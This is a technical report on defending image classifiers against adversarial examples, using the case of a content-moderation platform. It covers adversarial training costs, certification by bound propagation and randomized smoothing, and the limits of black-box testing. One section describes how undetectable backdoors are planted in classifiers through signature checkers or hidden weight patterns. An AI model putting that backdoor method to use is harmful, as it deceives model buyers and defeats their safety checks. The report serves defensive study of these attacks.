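Hardened models make more mistakes than ordinary models when nobody is attacking them. Bunzel compared each hardened model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design. At the ℓ∞ budgets, the hardened models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. When only models of the same design are compared, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 13.96 points and the other gaps change little.

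At the ImageNet rate, the platform in the running example would get about 85,200 more wrong labels a day. Even if retraining stopped all 100 attacks, it would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did more than 850 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Moderation has far fewer categories than ImageNet, so retraining may add fewer errors there. If accuracy fell by only 1.10 points, the gap between the top CIFAR-10 model and the leaderboard's ordinary one, the platform would make 110 extra mistakes for each attack stopped. It might reasonably accept that to keep out the worst material, but probably not to keep out spam.

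Hardened models can also help people attack other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples on hardened and ordinary substitutes and tested them on other models. Against hardened targets, examples from hardened substitutes cut accuracy to 13.16% on average, compared with 48.09% from ordinary ones. Against ordinary targets, the figures were 26.58% and 32.88%. Fenaux and colleagues had found ordinary substitutes much more effective against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, so the two studies agree only about hardened targets. Awad and colleagues used ImageNet and a large perturbation budget of 16/255, which may explain the difference. In either case, a vendor that publishes a hardened model gives attackers a good substitute for other hardened models.

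### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change it trains on. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of change, including spatial distortions and changes measured by different distances. Robust accuracy against the worst kind was 23.5 points below the average. Talluri also reports that in an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which covered nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models, accuracy under the worst attack for each model was below random guessing.

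This is a serious weakness for the platform, whose uploaders may crop, blur or cover parts of a picture as long as a person can still recognise it. The platform could train on those changes too, but the inner attack needs more computation for each kind added, and an uploader can still try another.

### Retraining with less

A defender who lacks some of the usual ingredients has several partial routes.

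Synthetic data can stand in for missing training images, but the defender still needs a model whose weights it can change and deploy. Results on the RobustBench leaderboard show that robustness trained with synthetic data survives strong attacks, since a newer attack lowered the top CIFAR-100 score by only 0.01 points. But RobustBench marks the leading entries as using no extra data, which means that their image generators learned from the original training set and added to it rather than replacing it. Choi and colleagues came closer to replacing it by starting from category names alone and using a generator trained on other images.

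Distillation does not even require the deployed model's weights. The defender trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the existing one, the teacher. In data-free distillation, a generator creates the inputs, so the defender needs only the teacher's labels or scores and the freedom to deploy the student.

Copying alone does not make the student robust, because an ordinary teacher gives wrong answers on attacked images. The defender has to record the teacher's answer on each unaltered image, then train the student to give the same answer on altered versions of it. The defender can generate these versions with the student's own gradients. This is adversarial training with labels from the teacher, and it has the same drawbacks. The student's robustness also has to be measured from scratch.

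The platform would not need a generator to produce training images, because it receives 365 million images a year, more than the 300 million synthetic images used to set the CIFAR-10 record. The vendor's classifier already labels all of them. About one image in 10,000 is adversarial, so attacks would corrupt few labels, but a student model trained on those labels would also learn the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The main obstacles are the cost of computing and the vendor's contract, which may forbid using the classifier's outputs to train another model.

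A less demanding approach is to train only a small final part, called a head, on top of a large public model that stays frozen. Yagoda and colleagues did this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They added noise to each CIFAR-10 picture, passed it through the frozen model and trained a head on the model's internal signals, without adversarial training. The method requires labelled images, a downloadable diffusion model and permission to replace the deployed classifier, but nothing from the vendor.

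Its robustness is doubtful. One simple head kept 49.19% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but only 5.00% under AutoAttack. A more complex head scored 56.00% under AutoAttack but 44.38% under APGD, an improved form of PGD. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should never be higher than accuracy under APGD. The noise that the method adds to each image may have interfered with the measurement. The 56% figure is not reliable unless someone confirms it with attacks designed for that noise.

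Starting from features that someone has already trained to be robust is not enough either. Yagoda and colleagues also list three models that were adversarially pretrained and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Under the 20-step attack, the models' accuracy was between 3% and 18%.

The last route is to fine-tune through a vendor's service, which requires only labelled examples and a vendor that offers it. Generating the attacks is difficult because adversarial training needs fresh gradients after every change to the weights, and a customer cannot compute them. The customer could estimate them by changing one input value at a time and watching the scores, but for a picture as small as those in CIFAR-10, this takes 3,073 queries per gradient and 21,511 for a seven-step attack. More efficient query methods need fewer, but still far too many to repeat for every picture in every round of training.

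The customer could instead prepare adversarial examples on a substitute model and upload them with correct labels. Mądry and colleagues discuss earlier work that trained networks on adversarial examples made for similar networks, and note that an attacker with the trained model's gradients could still reliably defeat it. The platform's uploaders do not have those gradients, so the method might still block attacks they copy from public models. AWS does not promise that its adapters will provide this protection.

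### The minimum a defender needs

The second premise is therefore too strong. A defender can retrain for robustness without the original data, and one who may replace the deployed classifier can do it without that classifier's weights. The actual requirements are these:

1. A model whose weights the defender can change. A public model or a newly trained student can take the place of the vendor's.
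2. The ability to put the new model into service. This has no substitute, and it rules out retraining for a defender whose contract, device or regulator fixes the model.
3. Gradients of the model during training. They come with its weights. Queries and substitute models are expensive or weak replacements.
4. Labelled inputs that resemble those in use, usually many more than ordinary training needs. The defender's own traffic, an existing classifier's answers or synthetic images can replace the original set.
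5. A stated perturbation budget that matches what attackers do. Nothing makes up for a wrong choice here.
6. Enough computing power for a large network, at about K + 1 times the ordinary cost. Faster methods reduce this to between one and two times, with some loss of robustness and a risk of collapse.
7. Tolerance for more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Better training has narrowed the gap but has rarely closed it.
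8. A test with attacks stronger than those used in training. AutoAttack is free to download, but a model with unusual components also needs an adaptive attack.

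## What a robustness certificate requires

The third premise is that certification needs either the model's weights or a model trained specially for the purpose. This is too loose for a model already in service, because methods that certify an existing network as it stands need its weights, and they work best on networks trained with certification in mind. The premise is also too strict, because the person who relies on a certificate can have someone else read the weights.

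### Proof, test score and permission

A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget can alter a given prediction. It applies to one input, one budget and one version of the model. A certificate for a photo at ℓ∞ 8/255 covers every picture that differs from it by at most 8 steps in any colour value, including pictures no attack program has tried. Some certificates instead guarantee that a detector will reject every successful attack within the budget.

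A certified label may still be wrong. If the platform's classifier confidently passes a violent picture, a certificate would only show that the mistake is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and that also have a certificate. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

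A classifier can score well under attack because the attack searches badly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One set of 60 artificial problems includes adversarial examples that its designers hid from PGD, the standard gradient attack. An entry that searches with PGD found none of them, while the overall winner found 45. Ordinary networks are not designed to hide adversarial examples, but a good score under attack cannot rule out hidden ones.

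Product approval is a different matter again, because a device can pass a regulator's review on test results without a single certificate.

### The margin certificate

The simplest certificate needs two numbers. One is the margin q, which anyone who sees the full scores can work out. The other is the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the input. Measuring both changes in ℓ2, a network f is L-Lipschitz if, for every input x and every change δ,

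‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

To flip a label, an attacker has to close the gap between the top score and a rival. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the rival by the same amount s. The scores then move a distance of √(s² + s²), or √2·s, while the gap closes by 2s, which is √2 times that distance. Since δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, it closes the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The label therefore cannot change as long as

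‖δ‖₂ < q / (√2·L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this relationship in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to calculate a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, and trained networks to raise that bound.

Suppose a classifier scores a picture 6.0 for "harmless" and 3.5 for "violent", the runner-up, and L is 2. The margin is 2.5, so the certified radius is 2.5/(√2 × 2), or about 0.88. This covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 but not the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. If L were 20, the radius would be 0.088 and the certificate would cover neither budget.

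Computing L exactly is intractable for large networks, so people use an upper bound instead. The easiest bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a change. It can be far too high even for two layers. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 0.1, and the second layer swaps these factors. Each layer can stretch a change threefold, so the bound is 9. But together the layers multiply each number by 0.3, so L is 0.3 and the bound is 30 times too large.

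The error compounds with depth. If each of 16 layers can stretch a change threefold, the bound for the whole network is 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius is about 0.00000016. Moving one colour value by one step out of 255 changes it by 0.0039, about 24,000 times the certified radius, so the certificate covers only the original picture. Zhang and colleagues call such numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous.

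A better bound would not make most ordinary networks certifiable, because no verifier can prove that a prediction is stable if an attacker can change it. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails under attack on practically every image at a perturbation size of 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could certify almost nothing at that size.

Some designers avoid the problem by building networks in which no layer can amplify a change in its input, which guarantees that L is at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes one run of the model and one division. According to Zhang and colleagues, these networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the method cannot be used with standard pretrained classifiers.

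A customer could use the margin certificate without seeing the weights, but the vendor would have to supply a valid bound on L, and the service would have to return full scores on the same scale. The scale matters because dividing every score by ten also divides L by ten without making the classifier more robust. The customer would have to trust the vendor's bound and would need a new one after every update.

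### Following every allowed input through a network

Bound propagation starts from a particular input and works out, layer by layer, how far each internal number can move when the input changes within the budget, rather than using one constant for the whole network. Most examples use ReLU networks, in which the ReLU function replaces negative hidden numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

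Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden numbers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Class A always scores 2.5, and class B scores h₁ + h₂. At the input (0, 0), A wins by 2.5 to 0. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1 in either direction, and the task is to prove that B then cannot reach 2.5.

The crudest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and B could be as high as 4, which is too high to prove anything. The estimate is too high because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ reaches it only when x₂ is −1 and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

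Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the hidden numbers depend on the inputs. For any number a between −2 and 2, ReLU(a) is at most a/2 + 1, the straight line that joins the ends of its graph. Adding the two lines gives

B ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel and the limit drops from 4 to 3, which is closer but still above 2.5.

Complete verification removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If both hidden numbers are positive, B is 2x₁. If only the first is positive, B is x₁ − x₂, and if only the second is, B is x₁ + x₂. Each of these is at most 2. If neither hidden number is positive, B is 0. This proves that B never exceeds 2 and A keeps its lead for every allowed input, and the proof is a certificate.

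If A scored only 1.9, the same search would find the input (1, 1), where B scores 2 and outscores A. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier, such as linear bound propagation alone, may do neither.

Running time limits this check because each hidden number that could be either positive or zero doubles the number of cases. Two of them gave four cases, and 50 would give about 10¹⁵. The leading programs use branch-and-bound, which splits on one hidden number at a time, recalculates the linear bounds and drops any branch that the bounds already prove safe.

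The small network also shows how much the simpler certificate leaves uncovered. The network has a margin of 2.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, as in the earlier example, so the margin certificate covers an ℓ2 radius of 0.88. The smallest change that brings B level with the top class is 1.25. The corners of the square that the verifier covered are 1.41 from the centre, well outside the 0.88 radius.

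A robustness certificate requires the model's weights, because the verifier computes every bound from them. The verifier also needs the architecture (how the layers connect), support for every operation in the network, and an exact description of the allowed inputs. It does not need the training data or any change to the deployed model. A host or device owner that can read the model file could therefore run a verifier on a model it has no permission to change.

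### The scale that verification has reached

The 2026 contest posed 3,373 problems in its main track, on networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. In 1,182 of those, it found a counterexample rather than a proof. Many of the problems have only a handful of inputs or are unrelated to images, so the results on vision and malware classifiers are more relevant here.

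| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Networks trained for certification | Not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
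| Malware | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| VGG16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because competing teams and other researchers proposed the problem sets and chose many of the problems for their difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 set, left out images that a simple linear method could certify. The VGG16 result is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only 18 problems, and some let the attacker change just one pixel. On the traffic signs, the winner proved robustness for none of the problems and found 36 counterexamples. Those are useful to know about before a car relies on the model, but they give no protection.

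The difficulty grows quickly with transformers, the design behind many current vision models. The contest's versions had two or three layers and about 60% ordinary accuracy, and the budget was only 1/255, yet the overall winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the set would rarely expose a false proof because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this set, had filtered out nearly all inputs with adversarial examples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

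Training a network for certification makes proofs easier to find but greatly lowers its accuracy. For one contest set, a researcher trained networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard version labelled 57.19% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The verifier ran out of time on 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, but the second figure is not proven. That model is a different and heavily trained network, so the gap is not due to certification alone. Still, a platform would find it hard to accept a classifier that gets more than 40% of an easy test wrong.

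At 2/255, the wider version's ordinary accuracy rose to 85.37%, and the verifier certified 60.28% of inputs. It timed out on another 14.33%, so robustness can remain unknown for many inputs even when a network is trained for certification.

Certifying live traffic is harder still, because each certificate covers only one input. If the platform's vendor spent 100 seconds, the limit in the CIFAR-100 set, on each of a million daily uploads, it would need about 1,160 machines running around the clock. Fenaux and colleagues also say that provable defences are often impractical because they require so much computation. Verification is easier to justify for a fixed set of important cases, such as the signs a car must never misread.

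The software is free or cheap to obtain. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool, and it solved 3,108 problems. But a certificate can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. Judges recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed entry, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the deployed model. Ladner and colleagues want future entries to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

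### What queries alone can establish

A customer with black-box access cannot propagate bounds through a network it cannot see, and more queries do not solve this. Suppose the customer sends a million pictures to a classifier and uses the answers to certify one prediction. A second classifier could give the same million answers but assign a different label to a picture the customer never sent, close to the one whose prediction was certified. The customer would issue the same certificate for the second classifier, and that certificate would be false.

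Queries alone can prove that a classifier is robust on a given picture only when the attacker's possible changes are few enough to test them all. If the attacker can change only one known pixel, raising or lowering each of its three colour values by up to 8 steps, there are 17³, or 4,913, possible pictures. A customer could submit them all, and if the label never changed, that would prove robustness to this attack, provided the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. If the attacker can choose any one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, the test takes about 5 million queries. If the attacker can change all 3,072 colour values, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible pictures.

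For larger budgets, random testing can easily miss a small region of errors. Imagine a classifier that fails only in a tiny secret region, where a random query lands with probability one in a billion. The chance that a million queries all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999

The customer would see a perfect record 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knows where the region is can hit it with one query, but the customer would need about 3 billion queries, or more than eight years of the platform's traffic, for a 95% chance of hitting it even once.

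Random testing can miss inputs that an attacker would easily find. In the weighted sum from the first section, an attacker who moved every input by 8/255 in the worst direction lowered the score by 0.96. With a margin of 0.5, an attacker with the gradient would therefore flip the label on the first try. If the directions are random and the weights are all about the same size, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The margin is nearly 29 times that, so random testing would essentially never flip the label.

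One contest entry, SobolBox, works almost entirely by querying the network. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and declares the network safe if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. On 21 image-generation problems with only five inputs each, other programs found 12 counterexamples and SobolBox found 10. The judges marked two of its answers incorrect.

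Statistical testing supports a weaker claim. If n independent random inputs produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is below about 3/n. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. If the platform checked 10,000 random uploads by hand and found no errors, it could be fairly confident that the error rate on that traffic was below 0.03%. This helps with planning, but the bound does not apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their uploads at random.

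To get more from queries, a customer needs an assumption about the classifier, such as a trustworthy bound on L. The customer can also use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input and certifies the majority answer. That certificate applies to the new classifier formed by the vote, not the vendor's original.

### Backdoors that hide from a reader of the weights

A defender who can read every weight still faces limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm returns an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the bank approves them.

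One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The inputs with valid signatures are the secret region of the thought experiment, here far smaller than one in a billion. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

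This construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from people who send queries. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checker, even though they could not trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built other backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. To plant one, the firm runs the standard training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

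These stronger results cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and depend on stronger assumptions. For random Fourier features, which use cosines in the hidden layer, the assumption is that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. For random ReLU networks, the assumption is that no efficient program can find a planted clique, which is a group of nodes, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

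A sound verifier would not certify the backdoored model at any perturbation budget large enough to include the backdoor's changes, because every input has an adversarial example within that budget. If the verifier could quickly certify an honest, robust model from the same training method, anyone could tell the two models apart by running it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no efficient program can tell them apart, so an efficient verifier must also fail to certify the honest model at that budget. The danger is that robust models will go uncertified, and the result does not imply that verifiers will issue false certificates.

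*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to networks that people use. The attack starts with a pretrained classifier, adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in its final layers along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, and hides the pattern with random noise. A trigger added to an image activates the secret direction, and the altered layers carry the signal through to the attacker's chosen label.

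A defender would have to solve sparse PCA to detect the pattern. This is the problem of telling pure noise from noise that is slightly stronger along one hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates. Researchers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also find planted cliques. The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because it shows that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast. It also requires the original classifier to have a large enough margin on nearly all inputs that the covering noise alone does not change its labels.

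On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the network. On a set of 43 traffic signs, it worked on 60.8% to 75.0%. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might still become suspicious, because the backdoor cut one network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.8% to 78.3%, while a clean copy with the same covering noise stayed at 86.8%. This check is unreliable, since the vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points. The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy clean copy, not with the original, so it does not rule out a test that rejects any model with added noise. Such a test would also reject some harmless models.

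Neither paper shows that a typical vendor's model contains a backdoor, and ordinary adversarial examples work even on models nobody has tampered with. But a certificate at the usual perturbation budget may not protect against a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues allowed their trigger to change each colour value by up to 24/255, three times the customary limit for CIFAR-10.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. After 20 rounds of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input, which requires only the ability to query the classifier. The noise has to be larger than the changes the backdoor makes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. Enough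 noise to stop that trigger could make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

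## Placing a noise-removing model in front of the classifier

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input, is the main exception to the third premise. A customer with black-box access can use it because it needs only the classifier's output labels, not its scores or weights, and requires no retraining.

But ordinary classifiers make many mistakes on noisy pictures, so researchers add a denoiser, a second model that removes the noise from each copy before the classifier receives it. The defender owns the denoiser and can train or replace it.

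### A certificate for a majority vote

Let f be the vendor's classifier and x a picture. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value moves by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Suppose f gives label A, the most common one, with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g also returns A for every picture whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

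R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. Since pB is at most 1 − pA, a defender who knows only pA can use the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 90%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

The proof considers the worst classifier f the defender could have, given only that f labels at least a share pA of the cloud of noisy copies as A. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The worst f assigns A where the original cloud is densest relative to the moved one, and another label to the rest. The two clouds have the same shape and differ only along the direction of δ, so this f splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

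That leaves a problem in one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the original cloud, because a share pA has to fall on A's side. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which holds when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, a change of size 0.2 can cut A's share from 90% to about 68%, and a change of at least 0.32 is needed to bring it down to 50%.

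The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or one that gives random answers. The guarantee also holds for a service that accepts only whole-number colour values, because rounding the noisy copy counts as part of f. The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because for any larger change Cohen and colleagues describe a classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer flips.

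This protects against the secret region of errors that ordinary testing misses. An attacker can aim a single picture at such a region, but the vote is taken over copies of that picture with fresh noise added, and the attacker cannot predict where they will land. Suppose one noisy copy in a billion lands in the region. With σ = 0.25, an attacker who changes the picture by 0.5 can raise that to at most about 3 copies in 100,000, which is far too few to change the result of the vote.

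The certificate applies to g, not to f. If the platform in the running example certified a picture and then acted on the vendor's answer to the original upload, a tiny change could still flip that answer, however large R was. The platform has to act on the vote instead. The guarantee then holds even against an attacker who knows σ, the denoiser and every weight in both models, provided the noise is fresh each time.

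### How the number of queries limits the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If f gives label A with probability p, the chance that n noisy copies all receive A is pⁿ. If all n do, the defender can rule out, with 99.9% confidence, every p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies this bound is 0.933, and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.50, so at σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.375. This is the largest radius that 100 queries can certify at that σ and confidence level, because complete agreement is the best possible result.

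| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on pA | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds less to the radius than the one before. Disagreement among the copies reduces the radius more than a small sample does. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree instead of all of them, the radius drops from 0.62 to about 0.28. Doubling σ doubles every radius in the table, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, so fewer copies agree.

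With 1,000 queries per picture, the platform would send the vendor a billion queries a day, or about 11,600 per second. If the vendor charged a tenth of a cent per query, the daily bill would rise from $1,000 to $1 million. At 99.9% confidence, up to 1,000 of the day's million certificates could be wrong. These errors are easier to reduce than the bill, because lowering the allowed error rate to one in a million only reduces the largest possible radius from 0.62 to about 0.55.

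The platform can save queries by voting on every picture and certifying only a few. A vote takes fewer copies than a certificate, and the theorem's guarantee holds whether or not anyone measures the radius. The usual procedure abstains unless the leading label is ahead by more than chance would explain. With 100 copies split between two labels and an error rate of 0.1%, the leader needs at least 67 votes. An attack that stays within the radius may still leave the correct label with only 51% of the votes on average. The procedure will then usually abstain, and the platform can send the picture to a human reviewer.

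Classifying even 100 copies of every upload would take 100 million queries a day. The platform could vote on only the 10,000 uploads it trusts least, such as those from new accounts. This would take a million queries a day and roughly double its present bill, but attackers with older accounts would then face the undefended classifier.

### Training a denoiser for someone else's classifier

Smoothing an ordinary classifier directly gives poor results. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a typical colour value by about 64 steps out of 255, and a classifier trained only on clean pictures often misclassifies the noisy version. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy pictures, which the platform cannot do.

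*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a denoiser to go in front of it. The certificate then covers a vote over the denoiser and classifier together. Adaptive attacks broke earlier defences that used denoisers to remove the attacker's changes. This denoiser has an easier task because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added at a known strength.

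Salman and colleagues compared two training objectives. Write D for the denoiser, F for the classifier's scores, f for its label and L for the loss. The mean squared error objective makes the cleaned picture resemble the original:

minimize the average of ‖D(x + noise) − x‖₂²

The stability objective makes the classifier give the cleaned picture the label it gave the original:

minimize the average of L(F(D(x + noise)), f(x))

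The mean squared error objective needs only unlabelled pictures and no access to the classifier, so the platform could use its own uploads. The stability objective needs gradients through the classifier, which a defender with white-box access can compute. For black-box access, Salman and colleagues computed the gradients on a surrogate, an ordinary public classifier that stands in for the vendor's, and found that the resulting denoiser also worked for classifiers that weren't used to train it.

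They tested the method on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using ImageNet and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. They trained the ImageNet denoisers first with the mean squared error objective and then with the stability objective. The table shows certified accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, black-box access | Denoiser, white-box access | Classifier trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
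| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the denoiser recovers more than half of the certified accuracy lost by not retraining, and white-box access adds only two points over black-box access. Access matters much more on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at the same radius was 3% without a denoiser, 20% with black-box access and 41% with white-box access, compared with 45% for a classifier trained on noise. The surrogates for ResNet-50 were smaller networks of the same family, which may explain why they worked so well on ImageNet. A platform that knows nothing about the design of its vendor's classifier may do worse.

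The stability-trained denoisers gave larger certificates than the plain ones, even though their pictures had strange artefacts and looked worse. A defender should therefore choose a denoiser by how well the votes agree, not by how its output looks. Training takes modest compute. The ImageNet denoiser took about 9 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), and the stability stage took another 36 to 42 hours.

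### A test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on image-labelling services from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, AWS and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. They took 100 random ImageNet pictures, made 100 noisy copies of each with σ = 0.25, denoised the copies and treated each service's most confident label as its answer. This took 10,000 queries per service for each denoiser.

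Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy on all four services than smoothing without a denoiser. The stability-trained kind generally did best, even though it was trained using only public surrogates. When the team repeated the Azure test with 1,000 copies per picture, the certificates grew.

The experiment shows that a customer can obtain certificates for a closed service without the vendor's help, but only for small radii. A hundred queries cannot certify a radius above 0.375 at 99.9% confidence, so no picture in the main test could have reached the usual radius of 0.5. The services were also labelling everyday objects. A moderation classifier that has to notice a small weapon in the corner of a picture may lose more accuracy when a denoiser blurs the weapon.

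### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

The defender may not need to train a denoiser, because diffusion models already remove noise and several are free to download. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier without changing either model.

The only adjustment is to match the noise in the copy to the noise the diffusion model was trained to remove. At step t, the model's input is a picture multiplied by √αt plus noise of variance 1 − αt, where αt is a known number that shrinks as t grows. The defender finds the step at which (1 − αt)/αt equals σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √αt and runs the model on the result to estimate the clean picture.

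Carlini and colleagues stopped after that single estimate. A diffusion model generating a picture from scratch repeats the step hundreds of times and adds a little fresh noise each time, which produces fine detail. When the model was used to clean an existing picture, repeating the step added details that were not in the original, and the classifier sometimes labeled the picture based on those details. A single step left the picture blurry but mostly faithful to the original, and required a small fraction of the computation.

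On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of pictures at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method of any kind. A better denoiser and a better classifier both contributed to the gain over Salman and colleagues, who certified 33%. The classifier was a large modern network that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Choi and colleagues later ran the same kind of diffusion denoiser with a ResNet-50 and certified 49.2%. The tests differed in other ways too, but the denoiser seems to account for less than half of the gain. A customer cannot choose its vendor's classifier, so it may not get near 71.1%.

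Diffusion models also work at more noise levels than a purpose-built denoiser. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier labelled 79.0% of pictures correctly at σ = 0.25 but only 16.2% at σ = 0.5 when the model in front of it was trained only on noise of σ = 0.25. With a model trained in the standard way, on a wide range of noise, it labelled 85.5% and 72.3% correctly. The defender can therefore change σ without further training.

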